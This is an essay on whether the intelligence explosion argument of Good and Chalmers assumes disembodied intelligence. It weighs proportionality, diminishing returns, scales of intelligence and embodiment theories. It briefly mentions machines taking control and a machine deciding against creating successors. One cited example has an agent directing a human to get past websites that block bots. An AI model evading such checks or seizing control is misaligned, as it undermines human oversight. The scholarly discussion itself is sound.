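# Abstract or Embodied Intelligence as the Basis of the Intelligence Explosion Argument

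## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the dispute about bodies

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level because each generation of machines creates a more capable one. A machine that outdid people at every mental task would also be better at designing computers and writing programs, so it could design its own replacement, and the replacement could do the same. Many writers call the event "the singularity", although others use that word for any technological change too fast to predict.

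Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have disagreed about the idea of an intelligence explosion for some sixty years, partly over the role of bodies in intelligence. Critics object that the idea treats intelligence as a quantity a computer could accumulate by itself, whereas human and animal intelligence developed in creatures with bodies, living in particular places among others of their kind. Defenders reply that machines can have bodies too, and that a robot able to build a better robot would start the same process as a program able to write a better program.

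### Good's argument

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, credits the mechanism to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, and dates his first account of it to 1959. Good's best-known statement came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

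1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. Since it can design better machines than people can, it can design a machine better than itself.
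5. The same reasoning holds for the machine it designs, and for the one after that.

Good stated the last two steps in a single clause. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled them out 45 years later in *The Singularity* (2010). Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

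An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), gives a better idea of how he pictured the machine. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The training would resemble a baby's, with demonstration and reinforcement first and conversation later, so Good did not imagine a mind that learned in total isolation. But the robots in the essay are only cheap workers that the main machines design. Their "brains" stay inside the main machines, which keep in constant contact with the bodies.

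An editor's note to that essay comes close to the later objection about bodies. The editor suggested that in some very difficult fields, human scientists might keep an advantage over a machine because they could draw clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". The editor's example was psychical research, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

None of Good's five steps mentions a body. Only the first mentions construction, and there people do the building. The other four concern only design. This matters because his definition covers intellectual activities, such as designing a machine, but building the machine also takes materials, factories and someone or something to assemble and test the parts. A finished design for a program is more or less the program itself, but most of the work on a robot may remain after the design is done.

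### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers thought that academics had unfairly neglected Good's idea, which had spent the intervening decades mostly in popular books, internet forums and private workshops. He wanted a version with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. For this he needed some labels. Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for artificial intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises, each with a time limit and its own grounds:

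| Premise | Chalmers's name for it | Time allowed | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There will be AI | Equivalence | Within centuries | Brain emulation; evolution |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Extension | Within decades | Whoever has a method for making AI can probably improve the method |
| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Amplification | Within decades | Good's reasoning |

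The conclusion is that there will be AI++ within the sum of these periods, which Chalmers loosely calls "within centuries" again.

He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Whether the extension premise holds depends on how the first AI is made. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, but making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the brain it copies, so emulation would need to be combined with another method to get beyond the human level. The amplification premise contains Good's argument and assumes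 that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

Chalmers deliberately chose generous time limits. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, had predicted in a 1996 essay that a singularity would occur by 2021. Writing in 2010, Chalmers gave human-level AI a better than even chance before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Defining "before long" as within centuries let him avoid most of this disagreement about dates. He set shorter limits for the other two premises and thought that even "within years" would not be unreasonable for them.

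Every premise also includes the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motives. People might ban the research, for example, or a machine might conclude that creating a successor was not in its interest. Good had worried about this last possibility in 1962, and proposed letting a selfish machine enlarge itself instead of replacing itself. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. He avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion trivially true.

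Chalmers notes in a footnote, without pursuing the point, that it is not always clear whether bad circumstances prevent a system from using a capacity or show that it never had the capacity. He says that resource limits could go either way. A robot might, for example, have a sound design for a better robot but no factory. If the missing factory is an unfavourable circumstance, it is a defeater, and the argument survives with its usual qualification. But one could as easily say that a robot without a factory lacks the capacity to create robots at all, in which case the amplification premise is false of it. Chalmers says that the distinction will not matter much for his purposes, which seems fair if the successors are programs, but it matters a good deal for machines that have to build what they design.

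### Abstract and embodied intelligence

People who write about abstract intelligence treat intelligence as a property of information processing that one can describe and increase without reference to a particular body or surroundings. The obvious example is a program that writes a successor more skilled at programming than itself. The successor then does the same on the same computer, and only the code changes from one round to the next.

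Embodied intelligence depends on a body that senses a world and acts in it. For example, a robot might build a better robot with a finer grip and sharper cameras, which could then assemble parts that its maker could not handle. Some of the gain is in the control program and some is in the hands, and the new robot has to learn what its hands can do by using them.

The contrast has a longer history in the study of the human mind. *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, an essay in the magazine The Philosopher, describes one side that sees thinking as rule-governed manipulation of symbols, much like doing mathematics, and another that stresses the part the body and the environment play in thought. Authors on the second side disagree about how large that part is.

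An "abstract" intelligence is still physical, because a program needs chips and electricity and runs in one or more places. Good used the word "embodiment" in the abstract of his 1965 paper to mean that an ultraintelligent machine must store memory and meaning in some physical form. A computer in a locked room meets that requirement, but it may not meet the one the critics have in mind.

### Two questions

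Much of the dispute conflates two questions that have different answers and require different evidence. The first is whether the argument assumes intelligence without a body. The second is whether the feedback loop can still run if intelligence does need a body, and if so, how fast.

Defenders of the argument have mostly denied that it assumes AI will be disembodied software. Chalmers points out that it doesn't require an AI to be a classical computer program, or even a computational system of any kind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in their case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously, decline to assume that early AIs will be easy to "disembody", and conclude that objections to that claim are not objections to an intelligence explosion. These replies are reasonable, but they don't quite settle the question, because an argument can depend on an assumption that its defenders deny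 making. Good put the thinking in the main machines and treated robot bodies as accessories. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was primarily a software problem. If people are picturing software when they find the argument persuasive, it is worth checking whether each step is as plausible when the AI is a robot.

The question of speed is where a body could make the most difference. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones, and notes that either could happen without the other. He also shows what they would do together. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first round takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on:

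2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

On paper, infinitely many generations fit into four years. (Chalmers adds that physics would put a stop to this well before infinity.)

The sum converges only because every part of the work gets faster when the processor does. If each round also included six months (an invented figure) for building and testing a body, and this part did not get faster, there would be no date by which infinitely many generations had passed. At 10% a round, a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers suggests might be enough for AI++, would take 49 rounds, or about 28 years, which is still "within decades". If building and testing took five years a round, the same increase would take about 250 years, and the amplification premise as Chalmers states it would fail, even though every machine had created a better one.

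Proving that intelligence needs a body would not prove that the self-improvement loop stops, because the loop might run through robots. Even if the loop did run that way, the result might not be an explosion in any ordinary sense of the word.

### Who has taken which side

The best record of the early debate is a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on it after a conference on consciousness in Tucson in 2010. They planned to ask philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others to comment on Chalmers's paper, and the responses filled two issues.

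In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sorted the 26 contributions by attitude. He counted about four authors who wholeheartedly thought a singularity likely, another eleven or so who leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three mild sceptics and about seven wholehearted ones. These counts shouldn't be treated as a poll, because the editors had solicited many of the commentaries, several contributors wrote mainly about consciousness or personal identity, and Chalmers was classifying responses to his own work.

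Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, was one of the seven. He holds that intelligence cannot be separated from a body and its surroundings. Chalmers grouped him with three others who had expressed their scepticism "without really engaging" the arguments. Awret read him more generously, as apparently rejecting two steps in the case for the equivalence premise: that the brain is a machine, and that people will be able to emulate it. In a related 2017 essay, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that a mind's abilities depend so heavily on its body, environment and culture that it could not raise its own intelligence very far alone. Yudkowsky replied to him the same year.

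Chalmers replied to Heylighen that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, AI researchers can "simply build them in", either by putting the system in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating a body and its surroundings along with the brain. When he estimated how long brain emulation might take, he allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment, but admitted that such estimates "are not science".

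The equivalence premise allows several centuries, so it still holds if the first embodied AI takes a century to develop. The premises that take AI to AI+ and AI+ to AI++ allow only decades. If each new generation needs a new body and time to learn to use it, the delay recurs with every generation.

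## What kind of intelligence the argument needs

How much a body matters depends on what has to increase from one machine to the next. Critics who say that the intelligence explosion argument relies on "abstract intelligence" may be objecting to any of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a single quantity, and different systems have more or less of it.
- Intelligence can run on any suitable hardware.
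- Intelligence can exist without a body or surroundings.

One can accept any of these assumptions and reject the others. A biologist might believe, for example, that intelligence is a single quantity that only living animals can have. The argument as Good and Chalmers first stated it relies heavily on intelligence being a single quantity. It doesn't need the assumptions about hardware and bodies, although dropping the one about hardware may slow the intelligence explosion.

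### Hardware and surroundings

Some philosophers doubt that a computer could do what a brain does. Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that it doesn't work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that on either view the brain may still be a mechanism of some kind, so people could in principle build a machine that used the same processes. For this argument, he also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so he can set aside the worry that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything.

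Hardware does matter to the time limit. Chalmers supports the quick step from AI+ to AI++ by adding the premise that these machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. If intelligence needed a slow material such as living tissue, each generation could still create a better one, but we would lose this reason to expect AI++ within decades of AI+.

Speed is no substitute for intelligence, though. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his contribution to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, writes that if an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes between them. Chalmers, however, thinks that enough speed would come close to AI++ in practice, because a being that achieved in one second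 what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be many levels beyond any human. This seems right to me only for minds that could also complete the project slowly, which a dog could not.

Chalmers's reply that engineers can build in bodies and surroundings has some support in the work of Hutter and Shane Legg. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is probably the most abstract definition available. Their formal measure scores each agent from zero to one by averaging its expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. Even on this definition an agent needs an environment, because without one it would have no performance to score. But the environment can be a game of noughts and crosses, and the agent needs only some way to receive observations and choose actions, which is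 far less than most critics mean by a body.

### The proportionality thesis

Good's reasoning shows at most that each machine can design a better one. It doesn't show how much better, and a long series of improvements can add up to very little.

Chalmers fills this gap with a ratio, δ. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its maker, δ is 1.1, and he needs every later machine to exceed its own maker by at least the same ratio. To justify this, he assumes the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and in his reply to the symposium he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

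He also gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence produces only a 5% increase in the next generation, which produces a 2.5% increase in the one after, and so on. Then the total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and the series levels off about 21% above where it started. With a constant 10% gain there is no such ceiling:

| Rounds completed | Constant 10% gain | Gain halves every round |
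| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

Every machine in the last column is better than its maker, so Good's reasoning holds at every step, but there is no explosion.

Shrinking gains don't always mean a ceiling. If each round's gain were 10% divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3⅓%, 2½% and so on), intelligence would increase without limit. However, a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion rounds, which for practical purposes is as bad as a ceiling.

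The thesis could also fail because there is little room above the human level, or because more intelligent systems aren't better designers. Chalmers finds the first unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to arrive near an upper limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but replies that small differences in design ability can make large differences to the result. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He adds that the thesis only needs to hold for one class of systems, for one value of δ, and for perhaps a hundred generations.

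### Why returns might diminish

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level of it. He attacks the growth assumptions instead, and he has two objections to the Turing example. The first is that it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth round of self-improvement. The second is that using it confuses intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

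Thorstad's own argument relies largely on the observation that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond without restocking it. Even a better fisherman has fewer fish left to catch. Similarly, a machine may become 10% better at design while the next improvement becomes 20% harder to make.

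This is a good objection, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the machine's ability increases too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If A is the efficiency of the AI, the rate at which A increases is proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

where λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates faster than exponentially if λ is greater than β and falls short of exponential growth if it is smaller. So ideas can get harder to find without stopping an explosion, provided that they don't get harder too quickly.

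*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a similar threshold but separates making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do more kinds of research. The weaker of the two effects limits the whole process, so cheap AI researchers don't help much if some essential task still needs a human. The paper also defines an explosion more strictly than Chalmers does, requiring the growth rate itself to keep rising. Steady growth of 10% a round, at fixed intervals, wouldn't qualify.

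Thorstad makes a similar point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. But whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it.

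### Is there a single scale?

Chess ratings illustrate the problem. Researchers usually rate chess programs with Elo scores, and Ord points out that an Elo score is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by the odds. Both descriptions are correct, which weakens Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go. His other examples would need to be checked for the same problem.

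Hutter shows that the choice of scale can also create an apparent explosion. Suppose perfect chess counts as 1 and a program's skill I increases steadily towards 1. If one reports 1/(1 − I) instead of I, the score goes to infinity, although the program has only learned to play chess perfectly.

Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another on which it fails. He therefore restricts it to measures that match our intuitions well enough that, say, a hundredfold increase would count as superintelligence. I'm not sure our intuitions are precise enough for this. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but few could say whether he was ten times or ten thousand times more intelligent.

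Others doubt that systems can be ranked by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticise what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings fall on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. For any model that gives a system a score, another model that is about as plausible will give it a very different one. They note that without an ordering, whatever grows exponentially can't be intelligence. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others.

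Scott Alexander had defended the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He thinks intelligence, like strength, is a convenient name for a bundle of abilities that tend to go together. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother even if nobody can say whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, and Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler even if there is no answer about Einstein and Beethoven. The correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, is 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands is 0.76. Alexander thinks that if the grip correlation is high enough for us to talk about strength, the SAT correlation is high enough for us to talk about intelligence.

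His example of an explosion is a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still. Nothing about this is mystical, and he claims only that it makes the idea of an intelligence explosion coherent, not that one will happen.

I think Alexander is right about when we can call a machine more intelligent than people. If it beats them at practically everything, every reasonable weighting of abilities puts the machine first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this and still doubt that such a machine is likely. But a fuzzy concept isn't enough for the proportionality thesis, which compares amounts of improvement. In the steroids example, the steroids make somebody stronger only once. An explosion would need a second box with a tighter lid and better steroids, then a third, with the lids getting tighter no faster than the steroids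 improve.

There is also some reason to doubt that the correlations between human abilities will carry over to machines. Alexander attributes these correlations partly to schooling, health and brain size. He points out that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both verbal and mathematical tests, so some abilities clearly do improve together as models get larger, but this doesn't show that all of them do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that AI systems lack manual dexterity, among other abilities.

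### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers tried to avoid the dispute by replacing the word "intelligence" with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G. In the original argument intelligence was both G and H, but the two needn't be the same.

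The formal version starts with parameters, which are functions that assign a positive number to every cognitive system. Chalmers then needs four definitions:

- G *strictly tracks* H in a class of systems if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). In other words, H rises at least in proportion to G.
- G *loosely tracks* H in a class of systems if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which all the systems in the class exceed that level of H. (There must actually be such systems, or the condition would be empty.)
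- G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x can create.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from x. These are the systems that come from x through a chain of creators with ever-increasing G.

The two premises are that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us. It follows that, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far above human levels. We can create a system AI₁ with δ times our own G, where δ is greater than 1. Because G strictly tracks G′, the best system that AI₁ can create has at least δ times the G of the best system that we can create. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G, and the same holds for AI₂ and each later system. G therefore eventually passes any given level, and H follows because G loosely tracks it.

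Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. Suppose that people write a program that is 10% better at programming than they are, and that each program then writes another that is 10% better than itself. After 49 rounds, the latest program is over a hundred times better at programming than people are. Reasoning ability can improve much more slowly than programming ability. If a hundredfold increase in reasoning ability took a thousandfold increase in programming ability, it would arrive after 73 rounds instead of 49.

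The correlation is plausible here because writing a difficult program takes a lot of reasoning, but it may be weaker for other kinds of thinking. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. A measure such as efficiency could then increase without limit while the system remained worse than people at some intellectual work.

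This version no longer needs a single scale for all of intelligence, which answers most of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objections. It still needs proportionality and a scale for programming ability on which "10% better" means something, so Thorstad's doubts apply to it just as much.

### Putting manual skill in the place of reasoning

Suppose now that H is manual skill, such as the ability to assemble a gearbox. A program on a server has no hands, so it can become a hundred times better at programming without becoming any better at assembling gearboxes. Connecting it to a robot arm helps at first, because a better programmer can write a better control program for the arm. But if the arm has only two stiff fingers, they limit the program's manual skill, however good the control program is. Loose tracking requires manual skill to eventually pass every level, so it fails in this case too.

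The formal version allows two ways around this. One is to replace H with H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H. Chalmers introduced H′ with happiness in mind, since good designers may be better at creating happy systems even if they are not happy themselves. Similarly, a program with no hands might create a robot with excellent ones. Chalmers allows H to explode in "a line of offshoots" from the main series, so the programs could go through all 49 rounds as software and build the robot at the end. They would then face the delay of building and testing a body only once.

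This requires that programming ability can keep rising without a body until the robot is built, and that the last program can create it. H′ measures what a system can create, and a design for a robot hand can't assemble anything, so designing the robot isn't enough. If the program has no access to a factory, it is again unclear whether it lacks the capacity to build the robot or only the opportunity.

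The other way is to restrict the argument to robots with hands. Chalmers permits this, because the tracking relations need to hold only within some type of system. But G must then strictly track the ability to create more robots of that type, so it has to include the ability to build, not just the ability to program.

### The superteacher

After a discussion at Berkeley, Chalmers reported a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in the audience. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion".

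Almost nobody expects a teaching explosion, so the parody must have a flaw, and the original argument may share it. Chalmers doubts that we can produce a superteacher by teaching. He also doubts the proportionality thesis for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the limits of the brain may make returns diminish. In his terms, it isn't clear that teaching ability is self-amplifying.

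Teachers and pupils have both bodies and a culture, yet the loop of teaching doesn't take off, so even a fully embodied loop can fail to do so. This is probably because a teacher can't redesign the pupil's brain, and each new pupil has to start more or less from the beginning. Teaching did improve enormously when people changed something other than the brain. Astral Codex Ten counts the invention of writing as an early intelligence explosion because it let people leave knowledge for each other, though it may not have made anybody more intelligent as measured by IQ tests.

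A program that designs its successor has an advantage over the teacher, because it can change the successor's "brain" as well as what it knows. But it may not be able to change everything. A robot that rewrites its control program but keeps the same two stiff fingers is in much the same position as the teacher, and so is a program that can improve its code but not its chips.

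## What it means for intelligence to be embodied

A robot with two stiff fingers will be clumsy, but whether it will also be less intelligent depends on what hands contribute to thinking. If hands are just tools, a clumsy robot could still be an excellent designer of robots. But if a creature learns to think about things by handling them, or if handling them is part of its thinking, then a robot with bad hands will produce bad designs, and a program with no hands will do even worse. People who describe intelligence as "embodied" have defended almost every position between these two views.

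### Where the idea comes from

For much of the twentieth century, cognitive scientists modelled the mind on a computer program. In this model, the senses turn light and sound into symbols, and the brain transforms the symbols according to rules to produce a sentence, a decision or a perceived object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes several challenges to this view. The psychologist J. J. Gibson, for example, argued that perceiving is something a whole animal does by moving around. As you walk round a square, the light from its edges changes differently from the light from a diamond, so you can tell the two apart without relying on background knowledge.

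Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar view by building robots. His robots of the 1980s had no central model of the room. They ran on layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering about, each of which linked sensors fairly directly to motors. Brooks defended this approach in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. The same year, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*. Their followers see no sharp line between thinking and the way a bacterium sustains itself through constant exchange with its surroundings. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier added in 1999 that the body itself helps produce behaviour. An animal's walk depends on its shape, its weight distribution and its friction with the ground, as well as on signals from its brain.

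Turing thought that building a whole artificial person and letting it roam the countryside was probably the "sure" way to get a thinking machine. But he found this too slow and impractical, and proposed to see how far he could get with a brain more or less without a body. *Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is therefore only half right in saying that he held, in a 1948 report, that true machine intelligence must develop through physical engagement with the world.

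Philosophers now sort most of these ideas under four words beginning with E:

- *Embodied* cognition depends heavily on parts of the body other than the brain.
- *Embedded* cognition becomes easier because the thinker makes use of its surroundings, as children do when they find a quarter of eight by moving pieces of pie about.
- *Extended* cognition includes things outside the head, such as a notebook, as working parts of the mind.
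- *Enactive* cognition arises from, or consists in, a creature's own sensing and moving.

Many writers use "embodied" for all four views, which causes much confusion. In *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, Gallagher stresses the difference between causing a process and being part of it. On the embedded view, the pie helps the children think, while on the extended view it may be part of their thinking. If a body only helps with thinking, a machine might get the same help in some other way, but if a body is part of thinking, the machine needs one.

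### Four claims about bodies

Saying that intelligence is embodied can amount to any of at least three claims about what a body does. A fourth claim is that it isn't needed at all. They have different consequences for a machine that has learned mainly from human text:

| Claim | Role of the body | Consequence for a machine trained on human text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | It is part of what intelligence is | The machine can't be intelligent, however well it performs |
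| Acquisition | Nothing can become intelligent without one | The machine can't be intelligent, unless it inherits what the writers learned with their bodies |
| Efficiency | It makes learning faster or cheaper | The machine can be intelligent, but needs more data or computing power |
| Grounding only | None, if something else connects symbols to the things they are about | The machine can be intelligent if text, feedback or tools provide the connection |

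The constitution claim implies the acquisition claim, since nothing can become intelligent without a body if nothing can be intelligent without one. Someone who thinks only grounding is needed must reject both, but can still accept the efficiency claim.

Most of the evidence for these claims comes from people. Babies learn about objects by grabbing them, and children do division better when they can handle the pie they are dividing. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, thinks it very likely that a person born without any working senses, including the bodily ones, would never learn to think. But he also points out that a claim about humans is much weaker than a claim about every possible thinker, and only the broader claim applies to machines. Aquinas, for example, thought that human thought begins in the senses but allowed that angels could think without them.

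In his interview with The Philosopher, Peter Wolfendale distinguishes the conditions that enable us to think from constraints on what we can think. People judge the direction of a noise with a rule of thumb that relies on the distance between their ears, but it doesn't follow that all thought relies on rules of thumb. His favourite counterexample is the proof that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface may pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first no mathematician could picture it. Several mathematicians eventually found a way, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. Wolfendale thinks humans, aliens and AIs could collaborate in the same way. The example is good evidence that people with different senses can think about the same object, but weaker evidence that a thinker needs no body, because Morin had one.

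### What a machine can inherit from text

If the acquisition claim is true, it matters whether a machine can learn from other people's bodily experience. Chalmers thinks it can, at least in part. Most people who think about Barack Obama have never met him. They learned his name from others, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to Obama. If a language model can think at all, the same kind of chain could connect its use of "Obama" or "water" to the man or the liquid.

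Chalmers thinks such a thinker would still not fully grasp redness, pain or how to ride a bicycle. It could know their structure, such as how colours relate to each other or which forces keep a bicycle upright. This may be enough for an intelligence explosion, because an engineer needs to know the forces to design a bicycle but needn't be able to ride one.

Some evidence suggests that text conveys a lot of this structure. Chalmers cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, which suggests that models trained on text about colours and directions represent them in nearly the same arrangement as models that also process images. He also notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image processing got very similar results on standardised tests. However, tests such as law school exams don't require handling objects, so these results are weak evidence about skill with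 objects such as gearboxes.

What a machine inherits this way is also roughly limited to human experience. A program could read everything engineers have written about existing robot hands, but nobody has written about how a hand the program has just invented will cope with an oily gear. The program would have to calculate that, simulate it, or get someone to build the hand and try it. The more a successor differs from anything people have built, the more calculation, simulation, or physical testing it will need.

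### Grounding without a body

The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer come to mean anything. A program can shuffle the word "water" according to rules without the word being about water. Harnad thought that the missing connection had to run through the senses. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but deny that it takes a body. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

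1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. An agent in a purely digital environment can have all four properties.
3. So intelligence doesn't require a body.
4. Motivation, causal understanding and learning from experience all require grounding, and prediction alone isn't enough for intelligence.
5. So intelligence requires grounding.

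Ma and Narayanan derived the list of properties by comparing five established definitions of intelligence. Motivation requires grounding because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to prefer one state to another, so the preference has to come from outside. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes. Learning from experience combines a way to tell good states from bad ones with a way to reach the good ones. Prediction is the only property that does not require grounding, and Ma and Narayanan take language models as proof of this.

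They also describe what such an agent might look like. A language model running on a server explores the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative human asks it to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent looks for work, sells code fixes and small programs, checks which activities pay best and expands those. The human transfers money and gets past websites that block bots, but only on the agent's instructions.

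Step 5 doesn't follow from the rest, because the four properties are supposed to be enough for intelligence but may not be necessary for it. Similarly, owning a house requires a deed and is enough to have somewhere to live, but a renter has somewhere to live without a deed. Ma and Narayanan reply in effect that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. That helps, but it doesn't rule out every other combination.

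Step 2 matters more to the dispute about bodies, though, and its weakest part is the source of the grounding. In their example, a human sets the goals and runs the errands. They also cite training on human ratings as a way for a system to learn which answers are better. In both cases, humans, who have bodies, supply what the agent lacks, so a critic could say that the agent still depends on someone else's body.

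One way to test this is to remove the human. The agent then needs another source of feedback, which many digital tasks provide. The rules of Go determine who has won, a test suite shows whether a program works, and a bank balance shows whether a business is making money. A person has to choose the goal but needn't judge each attempt. However, nothing similar replaces the errands the human ran. Without a human or a robot, an agent can't solder a wire or repair the server it runs on. (Ma and Narayanan assume that electricity and computing power are practically free.) So step 2 seems right for a program that writes programs, as long as someone else maintains the hardware, but it is much less convincing for a machine that has to build things.

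Their definitions also make the disagreement look larger than it is. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, which is less than Brooks or Varela meant by it, but they then require an agent to sense and act continuously in an environment with consistent rules, which is much of what Brooks wanted. If the agent's inputs and tools counted as its body, many enactivists could accept much of the argument.

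They think a system could learn about gravity from video, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that a body may be the only tractable way to get a sense of how physical things behave. They treat this as a practical constraint, not a theoretical one. That is fair for a paper about what intelligence requires, but the intelligence explosion argument also depends on how long learning takes. If a system needed a thousand years to learn to build things without a body, the fact that it could do so in principle would make little difference to that argument.

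### Thinking without any grounding

Chalmers goes further than Ma and Narayanan by imagining a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses and has no mental images. It could start with arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also think about itself, truth, causation, and perhaps what might be causing its thoughts. Since such a thinker seems conceivable, he takes it to be possible unless somebody can show what would prevent it.

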